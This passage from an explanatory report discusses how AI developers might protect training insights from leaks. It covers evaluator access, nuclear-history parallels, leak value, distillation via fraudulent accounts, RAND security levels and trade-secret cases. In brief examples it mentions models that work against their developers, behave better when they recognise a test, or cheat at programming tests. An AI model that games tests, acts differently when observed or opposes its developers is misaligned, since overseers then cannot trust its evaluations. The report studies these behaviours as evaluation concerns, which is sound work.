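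What remained in the report may also help competitors a little. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. A rival unsure about handing more of its research to AI systems now has a reason to try. Anthropic let METR publish this observation about the behaviour of a whole company.

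An evaluator may also see the internal records of two leading developers at the same time, which few employees ever do. METR has people inside Anthropic and an agreement to work inside OpenAI. Different people may do the two jobs, and nothing suggests that METR has misused what it knows. But an evaluator who has seen how one company solved a problem could find it hard to forget the solution when asked for an opinion at the other.

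Developers can't remove this problem by showing evaluators only what is harmless to disclose. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, in the story NDTV carried, that the main difficulty is that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For its first task at OpenAI, for example, Apollo has to judge whether training gave the models any incentive to work against their developers, so it needs to know what the training rewarded, which is part of the recipe.

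## Whether a recipient can use a leaked insight

Someone who receives a 30 KB training recipe still has to train a model with it, and if they would have worked out the recipe a month later, the leak saves them only a month. Premise 5 of the argument about small leaks is that the recipient can act on an insight and would not have had it soon anyway. The strongest objections to the argument are to this premise.

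### Compute, data and engineers

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. The compute for even an efficient frontier run costs far more than most people can spend. But a thief without that money can sell the recipe to someone who has it. A developer assessing a leak should therefore consider the richest likely buyer, not only the first recipient.

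Insights that apply after the main training run need much less. Even a small team or one person can afford to apply fine-tuning and prompting methods to a public model, so RAND thinks these methods may deserve particular attention. Public models are now good enough for this to matter. In April 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download. It scores 151.6 on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That puts it between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came out in November and December 2025.

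A developer can also use training insights with far less compute than the leaders have. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, scores 148.2, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released almost six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train. If algorithms improve 3-fold to 10-fold a year, six months of average progress would explain only a 1.7-fold to 3-fold difference in compute. Moonshot may have had an unusually efficient recipe or trained on the outputs of other companies' models. The GPT-5 estimate may also be wrong, since Epoch AI labels it speculative. But the comparison suggests that a company with a tenth of a leader's compute can make good use of what the leader knows.

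Data is an obstacle mainly when an insight depends on text a developer has bought or generated. Engineering talent is the hardest requirement to assess, because part of it is knowledge that nobody has written down.

### What it took to copy the atomic bomb

Physics Today quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and transfer in documents or computer files. If recipients also need tacit knowledge, a leaked file may be much less useful to them than to the people who wrote it.

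The definition comes from a classic study by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it. MacKenzie reprinted the study in his essay collection *Knowing Machines* (1996).

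Their evidence came from the history of the first bomb, interviews with American designers, and the experience of countries that built weapons later. The first bomb took far more work than its designers expected. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the design. Physicists had the basic idea by early 1943. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom worked on engineering problems nobody had foreseen.

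The nuclear weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that their computer models left out important physics, and they relied on judgement built up over years of working with experienced colleagues. One had tried to write all this knowledge down in a secret textbook, but had given up. They thought a new designer needed five years to become useful.

The later programmes show how much a leaked design helped.

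| Country | What it had from an earlier programme | Years to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 3 (1942–1945) |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed diagram and description of the American bomb | 4 (1945–1949) |
| Britain | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote largely from memory | 5 (1947–1952) |
| France | No design that MacKenzie and Spinardi could find evidence of | 5 (1955–1960) |
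| China | Some papers that Soviet advisers left behind | About 9 (1955–1964) |

The Soviet Union set out to copy the American bomb using information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Officials questioned his request for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. But the stolen material gave his team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had, much as the leak reduced the work in the example of the eight designs.

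Britain had the information and some of the people, yet it took as long to build a bomb as France, which had neither. American officials said that Pakistan later received a complete, tested bomb design from China and needed several years to master it.

We can't tell from these dates how much of the delay came from missing skill. Each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, which may have taken longer than the design, and some had more money or urgency than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi make these points, and add that the designers may have stressed their own judgement because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi also note that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if success depends heavily on skills that only earlier designers had.

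In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a paper in the CIA's journal, Dennis (2013) adds the example of Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory. Its first two tests failed even though its staff had access to the first laboratory's documents. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Livermore had chosen not to copy the earlier designs. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often, cost more and take longer.

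### How far the comparison applies to AI

A rival AI developer starts from a much better position than the Soviet scientists, who had to create an industry. It already has data centres and staff who have trained many models, so it only needs to change its recipe. The hydrogen bomb may be a closer parallel. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first weapon than for later ones. Similarly, it may matter more for a company's first large model than for its tenth.

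Tacit knowledge also becomes less important as people build it into tools. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make the reaction work, but laboratories later bought machines that did it. Similarly, a programmer can now use Adam by typing its name instead of writing out the eight lines. A new secret has not yet been built into a tool, so the recipient has to write and debug his own version.

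A recipient can try a leaked training technique on a small model within hours and learn from the result, whereas a weapons designer might wait years for a full test. This works less well for techniques whose gains appear only at large scale, because a small test can't show the recipient whether he has made a mistake, though an engineer who has seen the technique work could tell him.

For that reason, a person can leak an insight more completely than a file can. In the 1930s, physicists outside Berkeley often could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from its Berkeley inventors' published papers. Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his would work. Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees of a leading American AI company have fairly broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory, so the insights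 could leak when rivals recruit these employees as well as when spies approach them. An employee who changes jobs takes both the recipe and the skill to use it. An outside evaluator who has read the same documents for six weeks takes much less of the skill, so his knowledge is less useful to a rival without experienced engineers, though what he read may be enough for a rival that has them.

### What a leak is worth if the recipient would have found the insight anyway

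An insight loses its value as a secret once others find it or something better. To a particular recipient, a leak is worth only its counterfactual value, the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it.

One way to express the size of a gain is as time. Suppose a recipient's algorithms would have improved at an average rate of threefold a year. A leaked insight that makes training 1.5 times as efficient puts the recipient ahead by

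```
months = 12 × log(gain) / log(yearly progress)
       = 12 × log(1.5) / log(3)
       ≈ 4.4
```

The formula uses logarithms because efficiency gains compound. If training efficiency triples every year, training is 1.5 times as efficient after 4.4 months and 2.25 times after 8.8 months. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, and Epoch AI's best guess is closer to tenfold a year.

| Gain from the insight | At 3-fold progress a year | At 10-fold progress a year |
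|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 months | 1.0 month |
| 1.5 | 4.4 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 12 months |

These figures measure the size of the head start, not how long it lasts. If the recipient would have found the 1.5-fold insight alone in ten months, it spends those ten months 4.4 months ahead of where it would have been, and then the head start disappears. If it would have found the insight a week later, the leak is worth almost nothing, even if the gain is tenfold.

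The money saved depends on how long the benefit lasts. Let T be the number of months until the recipient would have had the insight working without the leak, L the number of months until something better replaces it, and S the number of months the recipient needs to get the leaked version working:

```
saving = monthly training budget × (1 − 1/gain) × (min(T, L) − S)
```

Here min(T, L) is the smaller of T and L, and the saving is zero if S is larger than that. Tacit knowledge affects S, since a recipient without experienced engineers takes longer. The table applies the formula to a 1.5-fold gain and a training budget of $20 million a month, so each month of benefit saves about $6.7 million. All the times are invented.

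| Finds it alone after (T) | Replaced after (L) | Time to get it working (S) | Months of benefit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | 1 month | 11 | $73 million |
| 12 months | 24 months | 6 months | 6 | $40 million |
| 12 months | 5 months | 1 month | 4 | $27 million |
| 3 months | 24 months | 1 month | 2 | $13 million |
| 3 months | 24 months | 6 months | 0 | Nothing |

The formula leaves out what a recipient would have spent on research to find the insight alone. It also treats T as known, though in practice both the developer and the thief can only guess at it.

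T probably varies a great deal between insights, and not according to their size. An idea that many researchers are already considering may occur to a rival within weeks. A twenty-digit number that records the result of a long search is just as short, but a rival can replace it only by running its own search. A rival would also have to run its own experiments to learn which of several ideas worked at full scale. The small leaks with the highest counterfactual value are therefore probably the results of expensive experiments, rather than clever ideas that rivals could easily have themselves.

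### How quickly rivals catch up

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a leak, but researchers can measure how long followers take to match the leaders. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

The lag varies widely around the average. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for skill at hacking and computer security in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) put the lag of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, at 3.4 months, which was the age of GPT-5.4, the closed model whose score it had matched on another index. The best closed model by then scored 60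 against GLM-5.2's 51, so the 3.4 months does not measure how long GLM-5.2 would need to catch up with the best one.

A leak that gives a 1.5-fold gain would not close a four-month lag, even though it is worth 4.4 months of algorithmic progress, because the leaders also increase their compute. If effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, a 1.5-fold gain equals only 1.8 months of the leaders' combined progress in algorithms and compute.

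A short lag could mean that insights leak quickly, through spies, departing employees or careless talk, in which case stopping the leaks would make the lag longer. But it could also mean that insights are easy to rediscover, especially for a follower who already knows that something is possible. The lag would then be much the same without leaks. Published papers, hiring and training on the leaders' outputs could produce the same four-month lag.

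Two examples from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a test called WeirdML, suggest that competitors may catch up faster when they know the general approach. Meta's Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, arrived only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, whose general approach OpenAI had made public.

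The comparison is inconclusive. DeepSeek may have started its work before o1-preview came out, and more companies had large computers in 2024 than in 2023. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also name distillation from reasoning models among the innovations that helped DeepSeek, which would make R1 partly a copy. Still, a capable follower needed only a public product and a few general statements to get close in four months, so the secrecy of the full recipe cannot have delayed it for long.

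The lag puts a rough limit on how much one more leak can help a follower. A follower that is four months behind will have a model like today's best in about four months with the leaks and other help it already gets, so one more leak can bring that model forward by at most four months. This limit applies only to matching today's leaders, since a follower might combine the insight with its own ideas and overtake them. It also doesn't show what would happen if every existing leak stopped at once, because some of them may be the reason the lag is only four months.

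### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a rival copy abilities without the recipe or the weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

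| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, and use and coordination of tools |

In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced worked examples for training. In others, it had Claude score answers against a set of criteria. Those scores could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a rival may avoid some of the work of building its own grader.

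These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors. It says it identified each company with high confidence from technical records such as network addresses, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. But it gives no measure of how much the copying improved anyone's models. It also had a political interest, because it supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that people wrongly take the Chinese companies' rapid progress as proof that the restrictions don't work, when much of that progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

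The boundary between theft and normal practice is also unclear. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, placed the accusations in a years-long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate and widely used way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

If the accusations are broadly right, they show how much data can leave by a route that no research environment controls. At 4 KB an exchange, 16 million exchanges come to about 64 GB. Exporting that much under a cap of 100 MB a week would take about 12 years, but customers can download it because the company sells answers.

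A rival who can copy a released model this way has less need of a leaked recipe to match it, and may be able to start copying soon after the release. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many leaks about a model already on sale, such as an observation about how it behaves, therefore add less to what a rival could learn without them.

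Copying a model through its answers does not fully replace a leak, however. A rival cannot query an unreleased model, so what an insider learns about one keeps its value until the release. Copying also passes on abilities without revealing how the developer produced them. Anthropic says that copying at scale takes advanced chips, so a recipient without compute would have much the same trouble with it as with a stolen recipe.

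### Recipients for whom the premise holds

Premise 5 holds most clearly for a well-funded developer that is some months behind the leaders. It has enough compute to use a training insight and engineers who can get it working from a short description, but it still lacks some of what the leaders know. The most useful insights are those it cannot observe in a released product or work out cheaply, such as settings found through an expensive search. The benefit may last only a few months, but the recipient can get it for almost nothing.

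A leading rival can use a leaked insight quickly, but it is probably investigating the same questions and will often find the answer soon. Even a short head start can be valuable because its budget is so large. If it spends $1 billion a year on training, an insight that makes training 1.5 times as efficient saves it about $28 million a month, so getting the insight two months early saves about $56 million.

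A government or company with money and chips but little experience training large models can only partly use a leaked insight. Nuclear history suggests that it would eventually succeed, but only after delays that written instructions alone could not remove. It could shorten those delays by hiring someone who has done the work. The leak might still save it more time than it would save an experienced rival, because it would also take a long time to find the insight by itself.

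A leaked recipe for a frontier training run is of no use to a small company, university group or criminal that can neither afford the run nor find a buyer for the recipe. But the same recipients may be able to use a cheap method for improving a finished model, because they can download an open-weight model and apply the method to it.

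## Controls that act on knowledge instead of volume

An export cap limits only the volume of data, so a kilobyte of training recipe can leave as easily as a kilobyte of meeting notes. A developer that wants to keep the recipe secret has to limit who learns it, what visitors can see, and what people can write down and publish. It can also vet the people who need to know the recipe and take legal action against those who pass it on. All of these controls slow research, and some make the developer harder to criticise.

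### Five levels of separation

Compartmentalization divides secrets among groups of staff so that each knows only what its work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the main way to protect insights. Because a developer can't keep its insights on a few servers, as it can its weights, it has to limit how much any one person or account can reveal.

RAND describes five security levels for insights, which correspond to the same five attacker strengths as its levels for weights. Each level adds to the measures of the level below. A developer can choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, for example.

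| Level | How the developer separates knowledge | Some other measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It doesn't: any employee can open any internal document | Monitoring of important computers for break-ins |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it | Encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Compartments have codewords, lists of authorised people and their own confidentiality agreements, and software keeps everyone else out | Screening of new staff, alerts for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research |
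| 4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and access to the most sensitive insights takes at least two people | Review of publications, travel limits, searches on the way out |
| 5 | The top compartments have separate, shielded buildings and share no staff | Security clearance, no remote work on insights, possibly living on site |

RAND follows one request through these levels at an invented company. Dr Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the efficiency of a secret recipe depends on the mixture of text. With no separation, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. At level 2, Chen asks her manager, and the recipe team's leader sends her only a summary of how efficiency varies with the mixture. At level 3, someone inside the recipe's compartment writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because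 the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and the summary carries a unique marker so the company can trace a leak. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and staff carry the summary between buildings on a storage device.

The summary is more harmful than the story suggests. It leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings, but its curve of training efficiency against data mixture could speed up a competitor, so it meets RAND's definition of an insight. Chen needs the summary for her job, but when she reads it, valuable knowledge spreads to a second compartment.

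Compartments also protect a long recipe better than a single idea. If four teams each know a quarter of a recipe, a thief needs an informant in every team to get all of it. But if one team knows all of a 30-character rule that doubles training efficiency, one informant is enough. Compartments still reduce the number of people who know the rule, which may be the most they can do for such a short insight.

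Software can also undo the separation between compartments. RAND warns that an AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest one compartment's methods to a programmer in another.

RAND thinks levels 1 and 2 impose little burden and many developers may already meet them. At level 3, staff start to notice the constraints, though defence contractors already work under similar ones. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates. The ban on shared staff is especially awkward for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Level 5 could also take years to build and might need government help.

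### What the experts agreed on

RAND based the levels partly on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended in person and ten took part remotely in their own time. They judged how feasible different methods of theft would be for each strength of attacker and how well the defences would work. RAND compared the two sets of judgements to find levels that were too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts individually.

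RAND lists four participants in the group with expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human intelligence (getting secrets out of people) and three in hardware security, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was therefore well suited to judging whether an attack would succeed, but less suited to judging how much a defence would slow researchers down.

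The experts largely agreed that insights need to be compartmentalized and that insiders and spies who befriend or recruit staff are among the main dangers. They also largely agreed on what belongs in levels 1 and 2. They rated several attack methods as feasible even for amateurs, such as using passwords that employees have left exposed or learning secrets from former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

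Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed and electromagnetically shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, but most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against hostile states.

The experts also disagreed, though narrowly, about productivity. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it slows work considerably, and those who stressed the slowdown generally accepted the need for security. They differed on whether the security was worth the lost productivity for a particular company. That depends on how valuable the company's insights are and how soon rivals would find them anyway, which a security expert can't easily judge.

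### How many people know

Compartments are meant to reduce the number of people who could leak. In April 2025, Dean forecast that number for the leading American developer, counting employees with authorised access to more than a tenth of the most useful 20 KB of sensitive information from the past 30 days.

| Period | Forecast number of people with access |
|---|---|
| 2024 | About 1,000 (estimate) |
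| Through 2026 | About 2,000 |
| During 2027 | About 200 |
| End of 2027 | About 100 |

The steep fall in 2027 depends on the scenario the forecast accompanies, in which China steals an American model, the American government steps in, and AI systems take over much of the research. If a company still needs its researchers, it can't easily cut off nine-tenths of them.

Even the small numbers leave a problem. Dean assumes that about 0.5 percent of these employees worked for the other side in 2024, roughly the rate of spies among the most important staff of the wartime atomic bomb project, and that the share peaks at 1 percent in 2026. At that peak rate, 2,000 people would include about 20 informants. With 200 people, if each has an independent 1 percent chance of being one, the chance of at least one informant is

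```
1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent
```

With 100 people, the chance of at least one informant is still 63 percent. Dean also expects at least one spy among the 200. A smaller group leaks less and is easier to watch, but one informant is enough to leak a 1 KB secret.

### Keeping the recipe out of the room

Outside researchers can do much of their work without knowing the training recipe, so an operator can keep training documents out of the environment that holds the weights. The operator can also give researchers activations instead of weights, or a masked configuration, which is a settings file with the sensitive entries blanked out.

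An operator can also disguise activations by applying the same secret rotation to every list of activations. The rotation preserves the distances and angles between lists, so a researcher can still train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations, such as whether the model treats a statement as false. But the researcher can no longer study what a particular position in the list does, because the rotation mixes the positions together. The length of the lists still reveals the model's width, unless the operator also shortens them and accepts some loss of accuracy.

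| Study | What the researcher needs | Possible without the recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Queries and tools | Yes |
| Training a probe to detect deception | Activations and labelled examples | Yes |
| Testing whether fine-tuning removes safeguards | A way to submit training examples and query the result | Yes, if the operator runs the training and hides the settings |
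| Tracing how the model works out an answer | Activations from many layers, and often weights | Partly, because this access exposes much of the architecture |
| Finding out whether training rewarded deception | Training tasks, grading rules and records | No |

Masking a configuration hides little if the researcher can open the weight files, which show most of the architecture. It also doesn't hide what the researcher can learn by observing the model's behaviour.

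Masking takes up staff time, because the operator's staff have to run the jobs that researchers can't run themselves. It can also weaken the research. If a probe works on one model and fails on the next, the explanation may be a change in training that the researcher isn't allowed to see. Masking therefore suits questions about what a model does much better than questions about why it does it. OpenAI's embedded assessors can see some training data and records partly because they ask why a model behaves as it does.

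### Outputs in an agreed form

The operator and the researcher can agree in advance on exactly what data will leave. They might choose a score from 0 to 100 for each of 40 tests. Each score has 101 possible values, so it carries about 6.7 bits, and the whole report is about 266 bits, or 33 bytes.

The form limits what a report can contain as well as its size. It has a place for test scores but none for a learning rate or a description of the architecture, so an honest researcher can't accidentally reveal a method. A program can check that a report fits the form without anyone having to judge its meaning.

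This protects well against accidents but less well against theft, because someone who intends to pass on an insight can remember it and share it without using the form. The scores also show what the model can do, which a rival may find useful.

The main drawback of a strict reporting form is that researchers can't report what nobody expected. A team that has agreed to report scores on hacking tests may notice that the model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test. The form has no space for that observation, although it may be the team's most important finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and adjust the scope of their work as problems emerge, and a strict form would prevent both. A sensible compromise is to add a short space for other findings, though someone would have to read them.

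### Review by someone who can recognise an insight

Content review means a person reads each export before it leaves. RAND includes a version of this at level 4, where the company checks papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive insights.

The first difficulty with review is volume. At the earlier estimate of 540 KB a day, a full-time reader gets through about 2.7 MB of text in a five-day week, so if researchers filled a weekly allowance of 100 MB with text, reading it all would take 37 people. A cap therefore helps to protect recipes indirectly, by keeping exports small enough to read. An operator that relies on review needs a lower cap than one that only wants to protect weights.

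The reviewer also has to know what counts as an insight. Statistical offices that let researchers analyse confidential records in a secure environment have an easier task, because their checkers look for figures that could identify someone, such as a table cell that covers only two or three people. There is no equivalent rule for training recipes. A reviewer has to know what the developer does differently, which of those differences are already public, and which would help a rival. Few people know all this, and anyone who does is a very attractive target for spies.

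RAND's level 5 scenario avoids creating such a person by having two researchers inside the compartment prepare each summary, which a security officer then reviews. But people who know only one compartment may not notice when two summaries from different compartments, each harmless alone, reveal something together.

Even an expert reviewer will miss some insights. The reviewer might approve the description of a technique that helps only at large scale, because it looks unimpressive in a small test. They might also approve a list of settings that took months to find, because it looks like any other list of settings.

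Reviewers also block legitimate findings. Suppose researchers submit 1,000 exports a month and five of them contain a valuable insight. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the insights and wrongly blocks 5 percent of everything else stops four insights and about 50 harmless exports. More than 90 percent of the blocked exports are harmless, and one insight still gets out. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever insights are rare.

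A reviewer who works for the developer also has a reason to be strict, because letting out a secret could end the reviewer's career, while blocking a harmless chart mostly annoys the person who made it. Allowing appeals to a second reviewer would help, but it would add more delay.

### Waiting to publish

A developer can delay publishing a finding in the hope that, by the time it comes out, rivals will have found it themselves or something better will have replaced it. In the earlier example, a rival that would have found an insight on its own after 12 months saves $73 million by getting it today. If the developer publishes it after six months, the rival saves $33 million, and after 11 months it saves nothing.

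Nobody knows in advance when a rival would have found the same thing, so the developer has to guess how long to delay publication. A cautious developer will tend to choose a long delay, during which other researchers can't check the finding or build on it. The delay also applies only to publications, so an employee who changes jobs before it ends takes the insight with them.

Delaying publication can destroy most of a safety finding's value. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. With a six-month delay, long enough to protect a recipe, a warning about a model could arrive after the company has replaced it. Publishing the warning at once and holding back only the method that explains it avoids some of this loss, if the warning makes sense without the method.

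### Vetting and contracts

Under all these controls, some people still know the insights, and the developer has to trust them. At level 3, RAND recommends screening new staff for sensitive roles, checking at random whether employees follow security rules, and having them sign a confidentiality agreement for each compartment. Level 4 adds a duty to report relationships that might expose an employee to pressure. At level 5, the company shares its most sensitive insights only with people who have a national security clearance or something equivalent, and not routinely with foreign staff. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so they could lose a good deal of talent under this rule.

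Vetting is unreliable. For example, the British security service cleared the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs for secret work. A contract can forbid people to talk about an insight but can't make them forget it, and a former employee may not realise that something they learned at work is secret.

### What trade-secret law requires

American law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out. The definition doesn't depend on length, so a 44-character idea can qualify. Compartments and confidentiality agreements therefore also serve as evidence that the company took reasonable measures. But a rival may lawfully discover the same thing independently or work it out from a product.

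The government can prosecute someone who steals trade secrets, and the owner can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, commercial litigator Sarah Tishler explains that an owner suing a rival company has to show that the rival received and used the secrets. Suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough by themselves. The Act also stops courts from barring people from a new job, or restricting what they do there, merely because of what they know.

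### Two cases

In the best-known prosecution, *United States v. Ding*, the engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During this time he was discussing a job as chief technology officer at one Chinese startup and founding another. As plain text, the pages would come to about 6 MB, which would take ten hours to export under a cap of 100 MB a week.

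In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. In August, the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence on that point was too weak, but the trade-secret counts stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

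The evidence against Ding was the files he had copied. His lawyers argued at the end of the trial that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. Prosecutors could still win because the copying left records. His lawyers called the material personal notes that would help him retain what he had learned at Google. If he had relied on his memory instead, prosecutors would have had no uploads to show the jury.

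Each trade-secret count carries up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus a day (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding*) and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The restitution is small compared with the money an insight can save, but his lawyers said the case had ended his career in the industry (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction.

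The law can do much less when a company can't trace its secrets to a rival, as xAI's case against OpenAI shows. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information to new jobs at OpenAI. Reuters' *Federal judge dismisses xAI trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February because xAI had not alleged any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but let the company try again.

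xAI's second attempt relied partly on what a recruit might have said. It concerned a former engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to GDN Online, Lin found that xAI had failed to show that he disclosed any of its secrets there or that OpenAI had induced him to take them. She also held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. In June 2026 she dismissed the suit for good.

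The judge ruled on xAI's allegations without a jury hearing evidence, and she did not say that employees may reveal their old employers' secrets. But a company that suspects a former engineer of explaining its recipe to a competitor will often have no evidence except that he changed jobs and the competitor's models improved. When an insight can be explained in a few sentences, the law mainly deters people who would copy files and people who already intend to keep their word.

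### When secrecy stops criticism

Rules that stop recipes from leaking can also suppress criticism, because the same sentence may contain both. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model cheats at programming because it could pass the tests for a third of its training problems without solving the problems. This serious criticism also reveals part of the data mixture and how the developer graded answers. If the developer removes the explanation, the public still learns that the model cheats, but outside experts can't judge whether the cause is real or whether the promised fix will work.

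The developer usually decides what to remove. Brundage and colleagues complain that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, under contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Readers often can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result. When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, METR could at least say so publicly, so readers knew to treat the remaining argument with more caution.

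Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the conflict between audit access and secrecy. A few members of the audit team could see the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for the auditors to read. The public would get a shortened or redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would also have to wait before taking a job at an AI company. This rule is meant to protect their independence, but it would also give any insights they remember time to go out of date.

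Financial auditors and companies considering a takeover already work with confidential information under similar terms, so the idea is realistic. The AI summary is the weakest part, because auditors would have to trust a system that the audited company might have built or might operate. The full report also helps only if someone who reads it is willing and able to act. If a board does nothing about a damning report, the public has only the redacted version.

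Employees' reports have some protection that evaluators' reports lack. RAND's level 2 includes a whistleblower channel, and American law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected crime. Neither helps an evaluator who wants to tell the public that a legal model is dangerous.

### Whether insights should stay secret

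Some people would object to controlling knowledge at all, because they think the spread of many insights is good. Researchers published the transformer, Adam and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the field built on them. Human feedback also made models easier to use and better behaved, so keeping it secret would have left other companies with worse-behaved models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that spreading techniques that improve medical reasoning has very different consequences from spreading techniques that make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction.

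Secrecy can also slow the developers who practise it. Dean predicted in 2025 that Chinese developers would keep few secrets while they trailed the Americans, because they gained more by learning from one another than they lost by helping a rival already ahead. A leader loses more by helping its rivals than it gains by learning from them, but the secrecy that suits the leader may not suit everyone else.

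RAND takes no position on which insights developers should protect. It says that whether society gains from spreading insights that improve AI in general is "highly contested", and that the answer may change as AI systems develop new abilities, beneficial or dangerous. Its levels are for a company that has decided to protect an insight, or that others expect to protect it, and wants to know what that would take.

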